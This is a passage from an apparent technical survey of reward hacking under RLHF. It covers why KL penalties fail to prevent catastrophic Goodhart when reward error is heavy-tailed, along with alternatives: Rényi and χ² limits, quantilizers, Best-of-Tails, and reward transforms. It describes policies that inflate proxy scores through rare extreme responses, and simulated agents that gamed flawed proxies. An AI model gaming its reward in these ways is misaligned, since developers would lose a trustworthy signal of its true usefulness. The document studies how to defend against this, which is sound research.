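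When the moment is infinite, the objective has no maximum. For any cap m, the policy that is optimal for the capped score min(U, m) has an objective of at least β·ln E₀[exp(min(U, m)/β)] under the original score, and this bound grows without limit as m rises.

The same problem had already come up in finance. Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, studied how to adjust a model of asset returns to an expert's view while changing it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. If the model is a Pareto distribution with a mean of 0.5 and the expert believes the mean is 0.6, no closest distribution exists, because distributions with a mean of 0.6 come arbitrarily close to the model.

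Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that when the optimum does exist, its gain in average score is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π). They call their solution assumption-free, but it assumes that an optimum exists, and their method for estimating it from base-policy samples requires finite exponential moments.

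Such an estimate can hide a heavy tail because, when calculated from a sample, it is always finite and never puts the optimum's average score above the highest score in the sample. For a Pareto score with exponent 3 and minimum 1, the highest of 10,000 sampled scores is about 29 on average, which caps the estimate even though the true value has no ceiling.

### Large gains at almost no KL divergence

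Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues settles whether the gain is unlimited. Take any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0. Another distribution then has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Shift the scores so that their original average is 0, which changes no KL divergence. Choose a constant c above M and a level t above c, and let q be the original probability of scoring above t.
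2. Multiply all the probability above t by a common factor so that it adds up to p = c/t. Multiply all the probability below t by another common factor so that it adds up to 1 − p.
3. This moves p − q of probability from scores that average less than 0 to scores that average more than t. The mean rises by more than (p − q)·t = c − tq. Since the original mean is finite, tq tends to zero as t grows, so the gain eventually exceeds M.
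4. The probability ratio takes only two values, so the KL divergence is p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Once p exceeds q, the second term is negative. The first is at most (c/t)·ln(1/q).
5. Because the tail is heavy, q exceeds exp(−at) for any a > 0 once t is large enough. Then ln(1/q) is below at, and the KL divergence is below ac. Since a can be as small as desired, the divergence tends to zero.

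Only the last step uses the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues assume that q exceeds exp(−at) at every sufficiently large t. Under the broader definition of a heavy tail, this may hold only at some values of t, but these include arbitrarily large values, which is enough for the proof.

For a Pareto score with exponent 3 and minimum 1, the chance of exceeding 10,000 is 10⁻¹², and scores above that level average 15,000. Raising the chance to 0.001 increases the mean by about 15 points and produces a KL divergence of 0.001·ln(10⁹) − 0.001, or about 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000,000 to 0.00001 increases the mean by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the divergence at this higher level is instead 0.02 nats, the mean increases by about 900 points.

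The table applies the same change to other distributions, raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to 0.001.

| Distribution of scores | Tail | Gain in average score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 3, minimum 1 | heavy | 15 | 0.020 |
| Log-normal (its logarithm is a standard Gaussian) | heavy | 11 | 0.038 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | heavy | 10 | 0.092 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | light | 10 | 10 |
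| Standard Gaussian | light | 10 | 50,000 |

Let q be the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. Moving a small probability p above that level gains about pt points and adds roughly p·ln(1/q) nats of KL divergence. KL divergence therefore limits the gain only if ln(1/q) grows at least in proportion to t. For the exponential, ln(1/q) equals t, so each point requires about one nat at any level. For every heavy-tailed score, choosing a high enough level makes the KL divergence per point as small as desired.

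The mean can even become infinite while the KL divergence stays negligible. A Pareto distribution with exponent 1 has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the Pareto with exponent 3 is only 0.90 nats. Drawing from it 1 percent of the time, and from the exponent-3 Pareto otherwise, still gives an infinite mean but reduces the divergence to less than 0.01 nats. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves that for common heavy-tailed reference models, including log-normal, Weibull and power-law ones, the worst-case loss over all models within some KL divergence of the reference is infinite, however small the allowed divergence. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) warns of the same problem for other divergences that grow like KL.

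Capping the score does not change much in practice. If the Pareto distribution with exponent 3 is cut off at one million, a policy can still raise the mean score by 15 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.001 nats.

Best-of-N can also exploit the effect, but only slowly. If a system uses best-of-N for a fraction 1/ln N of its responses and ordinary sampling for the rest, its KL divergence from the base policy stays below 1 nat for every N. As N rises from 100 to 10,000, the gain in average score falls from 0.54 to 0.42 for Gaussian scores, stays between 0.9 and 1.0 for exponential scores, and rises from 5.8 to 10.4 for Weibull scores with θ = 1/2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses a similar selector to show that a KL-based measure of information can stay bounded while the average selected score grows without limit. However, a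 gain of 100 points in the Weibull case would take more than 10⁴⁰ draws.

### From scores to text

The construction changes a distribution of scores, but a language model generates tokens. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the construction to language models by reweighting complete responses, using one factor for those that score above t and another for the rest. Since the factor depends only on the score, the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same for responses as for scores.

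A policy can produce the reweighted responses by choosing each token with the probability that the reweighted distribution gives it, conditional on the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a response equals the response's reweighted probability. The token-level KL divergences, averaged under the new policy and summed over the response, equal the KL divergence between the distributions over complete responses. The theorem therefore covers the token-by-token penalty that developers use.

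This works because text generation adds no randomness after the model picks a token. In an environment with its own randomness, a policy may be unable to make a high-scoring outcome more likely. An agent that buys lottery tickets has heavy-tailed winnings, but it cannot improve its odds in a fair lottery by choosing different tickets. The theorem might therefore not apply to agents whose extreme scores depend on luck. It also matters whether scores are heavy-tailed for a given prompt, because the policy does not choose its prompts. If scores look heavy-tailed only because a few prompts receive enormous scores whatever the response, the policy cannot exploit this.

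### What happens to true utility

The argument so far holds even if the error depends on utility, but it doesn't establish what happens to utility. For that, Kwa and colleagues use their Theorem 2. If a quantity is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence bounds its average, and the average returns to the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers and a continuity argument, but the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives the upper limit directly. A light tail means that some λ > 0 makes the right-hand side finite. If λ then goes to zero more slowly than the divergence, both terms go to zero.

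Together, the theorems imply that catastrophic Goodhart can occur under a KL penalty. If utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policies have a KL divergence near zero and an arbitrarily high average score, while their average utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. In the Pareto example, if true utility has a standard Gaussian distribution, a policy that gains 15 points of score with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise average utility by at most 0.2, and a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise it by at most 0.024.

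Average utility can also fall. If very bad outcomes are as rare as in a Gaussian, the same bound limits the fall to 0.2 at 0.02 nats. But if utility has a heavy lower tail, because a few responses do enormous damage, a policy that makes those responses slightly more common can lower average utility without limit at negligible KL divergence.

### Light-tailed, independent error

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues covers the favourable case, where utility and error are both light-tailed and utility has no maximum. It states that the average utility of the optimal policy then grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero. This is true when utility and error are independent Gaussians, but the theorem as printed is too broad.

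The theorem's statement omits the assumption that error X and utility V are independent, which the theorem needs according to the paper's discussion. If V is a standard Gaussian and X = −2V, the proxy score X + V is −V. Every stated condition then holds, but optimizing the proxy makes average utility fall without limit.

A light tail also doesn't guarantee that an optimum exists. An exponential tail is light, but exponential error leaves no optimum at small β. Let V be a standard Gaussian and X an independent exponential with mean 1. Reweighting by exp(U/β) raises average utility to 1/β and average error to 1/(1 − 1/β). As β falls towards 1, average utility approaches 1 while average error grows without limit. No optimum exists for β ≤ 1. The theorem therefore needs tails thinner than every exponential, so that E₀[exp(λV)] and E₀[exp(λX)] are finite for every λ.

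The printed proof is also incomplete. It splits the optimal policy's responses at their median score and bounds average utility from below by a sum of two terms. One term is half of that same average utility, and the proof assumes its conclusion by treating this term as infinite.

With the extra conditions, a short proof is available. Since exp(U/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), independence lets the error's factor cancel, and the optimal policy's average utility is

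E₀[V·exp(V/β)] / E₀[exp(V/β)].

This rises as β falls, and it tends to the highest possible utility, or to infinity if there is no maximum. The result does not depend on the distribution of the error, so the errors need not be log-concave. In the earlier example of the grader with a bug, average utility under the KL-penalized optimum rises steadily from 0.73 at β = 1 to 0.98 at β = 0.25, without the temporary dip seen under best-of-N.

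If the error X depends on utility, its factor no longer cancels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the resulting loss, in which the error enters through exp(X/β). An error of 5 points makes a response about 150 times as likely relative to others when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.5. The loss can therefore be large under a weak penalty, even when every tail is thin.

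### Whether training reaches such policies

Theorem 1 proves that the bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-performing policies. They think that under a fixed penalty, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which might allow utility to grow too.

The Pareto example supports the first part of this. With β = 1, exceeding 10,000 in one response per thousand improves the objective by about 15. Exceeding it in every response produces a KL divergence of 27.6 nats but still improves the objective by about 14,971. Under a fixed penalty, constant reward hacking therefore scores higher than rare reward hacking. The hope for utility has less support. A policy that always exceeds 10,000 in this way is the base policy restricted to scores above that threshold, and this restriction leads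 to catastrophic Goodhart if the error is independent of utility and much heavier-tailed.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, which changes the policy's incentives. In Kwa and colleagues' toy model of this case, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacked scores are. To raise the score without increasing the divergence, it must make the hacks more extreme while either hacking less often or lowering the quality of its responses. Once the average score is large, lowering quality reduces the score less than hacking less often does.

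Suppose utility is a standard Gaussian, error is an independent Pareto variable with exponent 3, and the KL target is 2 nats. Using all 2 nats to improve utility raises its average by 2 points. If the policy can also make errors above 10,000 more common, each nat used that way adds about 600 points to the score. The highest-scoring split of the 2 nats then produces such errors in 8 percent of responses and raises average utility by only 0.002. If the policy can reach errors above 1,000,000, they occur in 5 percent of responses and the utility gain falls to 0.00003.

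Kwa and colleagues also consider maximizing a bounded function of the average score, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL divergence. (The paper prints a plus sign, but the argument requires a minus.) Because the function is bounded, raising the average score soon adds almost nothing, and the best remaining improvement is to reduce the divergence. Since a heavy tail allows high average scores with almost no divergence, every near-optimal policy stays close to the base policy, and its utility stays close to the base policy's utility. Removing the heavy tail requires bounding each response's score, not just the average.

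All these arguments assume that the policy can find the extreme responses. RL learns from the responses it samples, and in the Pareto example a score above 10,000 has a base probability of 10⁻¹². A run that samples a million responses from the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a score. Training would have to reach these scores in stages, for example by first reinforcing responses that score above 100, which appear about once in a million draws. This works only if those responses have something in common with the ones that score above 10,000. The theorem can't establish this, because it uses only the distribution of scores.

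Real training also falls short of the optimum for ordinary scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average reward available at each KL divergence in a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to this limit. PPO and GRPO, two common RL algorithms, stayed well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over training settings. So did DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. Training that misses the best policy for ordinary scores may also miss the policies in Theorem 1, though missing the optimum does not prevent reward hacking.

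*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty of β = 1. It made the proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. A stronger reward model supplied the gold reward. With powers of 6 or more, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. This overoptimization occurred at growing KL divergence, as expected under a fixed penalty, whereas Theorem 1 concerns near-zero divergence. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the tail, because raising scores to a power while leaving β unchanged makes the penalty far weaker relative to high scores. A power of 8, for example, turns a score of 3 into 6,561.

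*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that real systems also don't use the exact penalty in the theorems, but estimate it from sampled responses and clip it. In the Pareto policy whose score exceeds 10,000 once per thousand responses, the log probability ratio is 20.7 for the hacked responses and −0.001 for the others. A batch of 1,000 responses has a 37 percent chance of containing no hacks, and the estimated KL divergence is then slightly negative. Such a batch doesn't reinforce the hack either. But when a hacked response appears, its score is around 15,000 and its penalty is only 20.7β, or less after clipping, so the update makes it more common.

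## Limits on the policy that hold under heavier tails

A policy under a KL limit can make a very rare output a billion times more likely, because doing so adds little to the KL divergence. Other measures give large probability ratios more weight. The more weight a measure gives them, the heavier the tail of the error can be while a limit on that measure still bounds the average error.

### Matching the limit to the tail

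Let w be a response's probability under the new policy π divided by its probability under the base policy π₀, and let X be the error in its reward score. Under the base policy, w averages 1. The average error under the new policy is E₀[wX], where E₀ is the average under the base policy.

The simplest limit caps w at some number C for every response. Then

E_π|X| = E₀[w|X|] ≤ C·E₀|X|,

so the average error stays finite whenever the error has a finite mean under the base policy.

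The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the variance of w under the base policy, E₀[(w − 1)²]. Since w − 1 averages zero, subtracting a constant from X changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[X] − E₀[X] = E₀[(w − 1)(X − E₀[X])] ≤ √χ² · σ_X,

where σ_X is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. This limit requires a finite variance.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is D_α = ln(E₀[w^α])/(α − 1). It approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

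E_π|X| ≤ exp((α − 1)·D_α/α) · (E₀[|X|^m])^(1/m), with m = α/(α − 1).

The limit therefore requires the error to have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). If the error has a power-law tail, that moment is finite when the tail index ξ is below 1 − 1/α.

| Limit on the policy | What must be finite under the base policy | Power-law errors covered | Weighting that gains the most score |
|---|---|---|---|
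| KL divergence | E₀[exp(λX)] for some λ > 0 | none | exp(U/β) |
| Rényi divergence, order 1.5 | third moment | ξ below 1/3 | (U − t)² above a threshold t |
| χ² divergence (same as order 2) | variance | ξ below 1/2 | U − t above t |
| Rényi divergence, order 4 | moment of order 4/3 | ξ below 3/4 | cube root of U − t above t |
| Cap on probability ratios | mean | ξ below 1 | equal weight above t |

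The last column follows from a lemma in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Under a limit on Rényi divergence, the highest-scoring policy assigns zero probability to responses below a threshold t and reweights the rest by (U − t)^(1/(α − 1)). As α rises, the weights on responses above the threshold approach equality.

In the earlier Pareto example, with exponent 3, two policies each gain 15 points of score. One raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.001, and the other raises the chance of a score above 1,000,000 from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00001.

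| Measure | Scores above 10,000 | Scores above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Rényi divergence, order 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Rényi divergence, order 1.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| χ² divergence | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 20.7 | 29.9 |

When the order is below 1.5, moving further into the tail reduces the divergence needed for the same gain, as with KL, but above 1.5 it increases it. The crossover is at 1.5 because a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 has finite moments only below the third.

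If its χ² divergence is limited to 1, a policy can raise the chance of a score above 10,000 only to about one in a million, which gains 0.015 points. The policy that gains 15 points with the smallest χ² divergence relies on much less extreme responses. It weights responses scoring above 5.5 in proportion to how far their scores exceed 5.5, and its divergence is about 665.

Real scores have a maximum, so all of these moments are finite, but they differ enormously in size. Cutting off the Pareto distribution at one million hardly changes its variance of 0.75. The cutoff makes the exponential moment E₀[exp(U)] finite, but its value has more than 400,000 digits.

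### From the score to true utility

Each inequality holds for any quantity in place of X. When X is the proxy score, the inequality limits how far a policy can inflate the score, but true utility can still fall while the score rises by a modest amount. To protect utility, the developer has to apply the inequality to the error or to utility itself. *Best-of-Tails* applies it to the error, and bounds the error's average size under the new policy by √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square size under the base policy.

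A stronger result is available if the developer knows the correlation r between score and utility under the base policy. Measure both in standard deviations, and suppose that a policy raises the average score by g. Utility is then r times the score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. The squared shifts of two uncorrelated quantities, each in its own standard deviations, add up to at most χ², so the remainder can fall by at most √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)). Average utility therefore changes by at least

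r·g − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)).

This assumes finite variances, but not independence or any particular tail.

For best-of-N with continuous scores, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about 49 at N = 100. If the scores are Gaussian and r is 0.95, best-of-100 raises average utility by at least 0.34 standard deviations, no matter how the errors depend on quality. By N = 200, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement, because χ² grows roughly as N/2 while the score gain barely grows.

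Linear weighting does better. If w is a linear function of the score and is never negative, then g = √χ² and the second term vanishes, so average utility rises by exactly r·√χ². This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided their variance is finite. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) takes this approach and recommends χ² regularization for proxies that correlate with true reward under the base policy.

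The weakness is that the correlation r is hard to measure. If one response in a million is disastrous, it may account for most of the variance in utility and still be missing from the sample a developer uses to estimate r.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This is the same as keeping only outputs above a fixed threshold, and it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method's main guarantee. If outputs have a hidden cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base policy's when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

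Suppose that one response in 10,000 does 1,000 points of damage and the rest do none. The base policy's expected damage is then 0.1 points per response. If every damaging response ranks in the top 1 percent by reward score, a 0.01-quantilizer picks a damaging response once in every hundred attempts on average. Its expected damage is 10 points, which is 100 times the base policy's and exactly at the limit. A maximizer might pick a damaging response every time and do 1,000 points of damage with each.

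Among policies that guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base policy's, for any non-negative cost, quantilizers achieve the highest expected score. Such a policy can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, because a cost that fell only on that output would then break the guarantee. Quantilizers gain the most score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as it allows.

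The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so it offers little protection when ordinary outputs are already risky. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. The base policy's gains and losses may roughly cancel, but a quantilizer can multiply the losses without multiplying the gains.

Another difficulty is that ratios multiply over repeated decisions. Two separate choices, each from the top eighth of the options, can make a pair of actions 64 times as likely, whereas choosing from the top eighth of all pairs caps the ratio at 8. For a language model, the cap should therefore apply to whole responses, because a cap of 2 on each token's ratio would let a 24-token response become almost 17 million times as likely.

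*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when quantilizers offer the best guarantee. Suppose that the average error X is at most k under the base policy, and that the proxy never understates utility by more than c. Then X + c is never negative, so the ratio cap applies to it, and a quantilizer's average utility is at least its average score minus [k/q + c·(1 − q)/q]. If the proxy can understate utility without limit, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee, because k limits only the net error. Huge overestimates may cancel against huge underestimates under the base policy, but no longer do so once the quantilizer selects the overestimates. Limiting the average absolute error would remove this problem.

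Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed proxy:

- In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, the proxy was how far right the car was. The agent that optimized it stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In a task where a one-legged robot should hop forward, the proxy was how far it leaned. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
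- In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score. The optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to rule out.

Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball. It covers an exact quantilizer, while these agents approximated one from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

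### A Rényi limit on reward inflation

The main alignment theorem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* bounds the gain in average score under a Rényi limit. It assumes that the base policy's scores are sub-Weibull with parameter θ and scale C. For any order α above 1, the gain is at most

C·(2^(1/θ)·(D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. For Gaussian-like scores (θ = 2) this grows as the square root of the divergence, and for θ = 1/2 it grows as the square. Under KL, no such limit exists for θ below 1. The theorem does not cover power-law scores, whose tails are too heavy to be sub-Weibull, although the Hölder bound covers them when the required moment is finite.

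The theorem's growth rate is informative, but its constants are very large. For Weibull scores with θ = 1/2 and a limit of order 2, the theorem with the paper's constants allows a gain of roughly 1,600 points at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero, and roughly 7,000 points at 10 nats. The χ² inequality allows only 664 points at 10 nats. Keeping only the responses that score above 100 produces a divergence of exactly 10 nats and a gain of 120 points. The χ² limit grows exponentially with D₂, so the theorem becomes tighter beyond about 16 nats.

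The theorem concerns only the proxy score, not utility. It rules out unlimited reward inflation at a fixed divergence, which is one half of catastrophic Goodhart, but a policy within the limit can still choose responses whose entire extra score is error.

A fixed penalty on Rényi divergence also has a different effect from a fixed limit. Suppose a policy keeps only responses above some score t, which the base policy exceeds with probability q. Its Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, the same as its KL divergence. For a heavy-tailed score, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the objective E[U] − β·D_α rises without limit as t increases, whatever α and β are. In the Pareto example, the penalty for always scoring above 10,000 is only 27.6β.

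Penalizing χ² instead of its logarithm avoids this. The gain is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the base policy's scores, so the gain minus β·χ² cannot exceed σ²/(4β). For the Pareto scores with β = 1, this limit is 0.19 points.

### Training with Rényi penalties

The same paper also tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 in its training runs, which made proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising them to a power. These runs used a fixed β of 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. The proxy reward model had 0.5 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 1.7 billion. The runs lasted up to 1,500 steps and were evaluated every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

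The gold reward collapsed under KL at powers of 6 or more, but typically rose and then levelled off under every Rényi order. Plotted against proxy score, the gold reward curve bent downwards under KL but kept rising under the Rényi penalties.

This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't separate the kind of penalty from its strength. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so with the same β, a higher order penalizes every policy at least as heavily as a lower one. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse, but the paper reports no such run. The divergence is also hard to estimate because it depends on rare responses with very large ratios, and the evaluations used only 16 prompts to estimate it.

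A second experiment added mean-zero Weibull noise to the scores, with shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. The gold reward again levelled off without collapsing. But the runs listed for this experiment use only Rényi orders of 2 and above, with no KL run for comparison. The noise also left each response's average reward unchanged, so no response had a consistently inflated score that the policy could learn to exploit.

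A third experiment, again with β = 1 throughout, tested a more realistic source of extreme scores. A policy learned to produce degenerate text that the target reward model, which had 8 billion parameters, scored highly. A second reward model also scored the text. Under KL, the target score kept rising while the second model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi orders 2 and 4, the two scores tended to rise together before levelling off, and the upper tail of the target scores was thinner, especially at order 4. Because the second model was also a reward model, its stable score does not establish that the text was good.

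### Best-of-N is controlled in one sense only

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* also concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when scores are sub-Weibull. Gui and colleagues prove that with independent heavy-tailed errors, utility under best-of-N returns to the base policy's average. Both results are correct, because the first is about the score and the second is about utility.

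Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy, so its Rényi divergence from that policy is at most ln N at every order. This limits the expected score for a fixed N, but the score can still consist almost entirely of error.

Suppose that utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the error is an independent Weibull variable with θ = 1/2. At N = 10,000, the winning score averages about 97, which is well above the base policy's average of 2.5 but still finite. A response with that score has a utility of 1 with probability 0.514, barely above the 0.5 for a random response.

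As N grows without bound, so does the score, while average utility returns to 0.5, so best-of-N does meet the definition of catastrophic Goodhart. But it approaches that outcome very slowly, and a developer controls how close it gets by fixing N.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Choosing N well requires information about utility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al.) proposes HedgeTune, which looks for the optimization strength at which expected true reward stops rising. The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is random. The average number of draws can take any value, so developers can adjust the strength more finely than by adding whole draws.

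Gui and colleagues use labelled responses to decide whether a task needs a lower N. They check on half of the data whether the top-scoring responses are worse than average and, if so, choose a cap on N. They then test on the other half whether the cap helps. The check and the reward model's overall ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a cap would help.

This kind of tuning makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it detects only failures that appear in the labelled sample. It also has to be repeated when the base policy or the reward model changes, since either change can move the point where utility peaks.

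### Best-of-Tails

According to *Best-of-Tails*, Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent reward hacking. They proposed χ² regularization instead, both for training on preference data and for choosing among sampled responses, and called the second version Inference-Time Pessimism. The method in *Best-of-Tails* chooses between the exponential weighting that goes with KL and the linear weighting that goes with χ² for each prompt, without any labels.

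For each prompt, Best-of-Tails works as follows:

1. Draw N responses and rescale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the Hill estimator, a standard estimator of tail indices, to the gaps between the highest scores and 1. This gives a number κ.
3. Set the order α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts.
4. Weight a response with score s by (1 + (α − 1)·s/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where λ sets the strength of selection, and pick one at random using these weights.

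The order α has a large effect. With λ = 0.01, a response scoring 1 is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 when α approaches 1, 3.8 times as likely when α = 1.5, and twice as likely when α = 2.

The paper uses "heavy tail" in its own sense, to mean that κ is large and many responses score close to the maximum. In its model, the maximum score is 1 and the chance of scoring within a distance z of it is z^(1/κ). The share of responses scoring above 0.9 is therefore 63 percent with κ = 5 and one in 10 billion with κ = 0.1. In the usual terms, a large κ is a very negative tail index, ξ = −κ. Caution makes some sense when κ is large, since selection can gain little extra score and the error may still be large.

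Under the usual definition, the method can adjust the weighting in the wrong direction. For example, dividing 100 Pareto scores with exponent 3 by a maximum possible score of 1,000 puts them all far below 1 and gives a κ of about 0.001. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value the paper uses in one illustration, α is then about 1.01. The method therefore classifies this heavy-tailed prompt as light-tailed and uses an almost exponential weighting.

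*Best-of-Tails* tests the method on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, using four reward models and N from 1 to 1,024. On the tasks with checkable answers, it pairs each reward model with three base policies. As N grew, best-of-N and exponential weighting often lost accuracy while their proxy scores rose. Linear weighting avoided this but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat the other methods in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a Gemma reward model on competition mathematics. In others it only matched whichever of best-of-N and linear weighting worked better.

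The linear method may have stopped early partly because of how the paper normalizes the weights. If the average score is m, dividing 1 + s/λ by its average gives 1 + (s − m)/(λ + m), which is the exact χ² optimum for a penalty of λ + m, not λ. With an average score of 0.5, lowering λ to 0.01 still leaves an effective penalty of 0.51. The exact optimum for λ subtracts a constant from the scores before weighting them, so it can concentrate on the best responses as λ falls. Best-of-Tails has the same problem whenever α is above 1.

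The paper lists other limits. The formula for α is a heuristic, a score distribution with several peaks can make the estimator inaccurate, and the estimate is noisy when N is below 50. The estimator uses only the top √N scores, so its standard error is about 32 percent of κ at N = 100 and 18 percent at N = 1,024.

A more basic limit is that κ describes only the scores. Many responses may score near the maximum because the prompt is easy and most answers are correct, or because the reward model gives high scores to a common mistake. Both cases can produce the same κ and the same weighting.

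## Clipping, bounding and rescaling the reward

A developer can transform the score before optimizing it, instead of limiting the policy. Taking the score's logarithm or capping it, for example, can turn a heavy tail into a light one. But a transform that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't correct any mistakes in the ranking.

### What a transform changes

Best-of-N picks the same response after any strictly increasing transform of the reward, because it uses only the ranking. Clipping is not strictly increasing, because it makes all scores above the ceiling equal. If best-of-N breaks ties at random and N is large, clipping at the 99th percentile turns it into a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent of responses.

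The invariance also fails when a developer transforms several scores and then adds them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats a reference response with probability 0.9 on both qualities. Another does so with probability 0.45 on the first quality and 0.99 on the second. The two responses have the same total Bradley–Terry score, so best-of-N ranks them equally. If the developer adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, the response with 0.9 on both ranks higher.

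RL maximizes average reward, so even a strictly increasing transform of a single score can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 1,000 once in 100 responses and 1 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 10.99 against 5. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the score, the first has the higher average reward, 1.61 against 0.07.

The table compares four rewards under the same Pareto distribution of scores, with exponent 3 and minimum 1. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 and is centred here on the median score of 1.26. The last two columns are for training with a KL penalty of β = 1.

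| Reward | Tail | Reward at a score of 1.26 (median) | Reward at a score of 100 (one in a million) | Extra weight on the score of 100, relative to the median | Does an optimal policy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | heavy | 1.26 | 100 | 10⁴³ | no |
| ln U | light | 0.23 | 4.6 | 79 | yes |
| σ(U − 1.26) | bounded | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | yes |
| U² | heavier | 1.59 | 10,000 | 10⁴³⁴² | no |

Taking the logarithm gives the reward an exponential distribution, so an optimal policy exists only for β above 1/3. Under that policy, the original score follows another Pareto distribution, with exponent 3 − 1/β. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the original score has an infinite average even though the average reward is 1. A light-tailed reward therefore does not guarantee a finite average error in the original score.

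A power transform can instead make the tail heavier. Raising a Gaussian variable to the power p, while keeping its sign, gives it a tail like that of a Weibull distribution with θ = 2/p, which is heavy for p above 2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* used this method to create the heavy-tailed rewards in its training runs.

With a reward between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base policy. This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The average error therefore stays finite whenever it is finite under the base policy.

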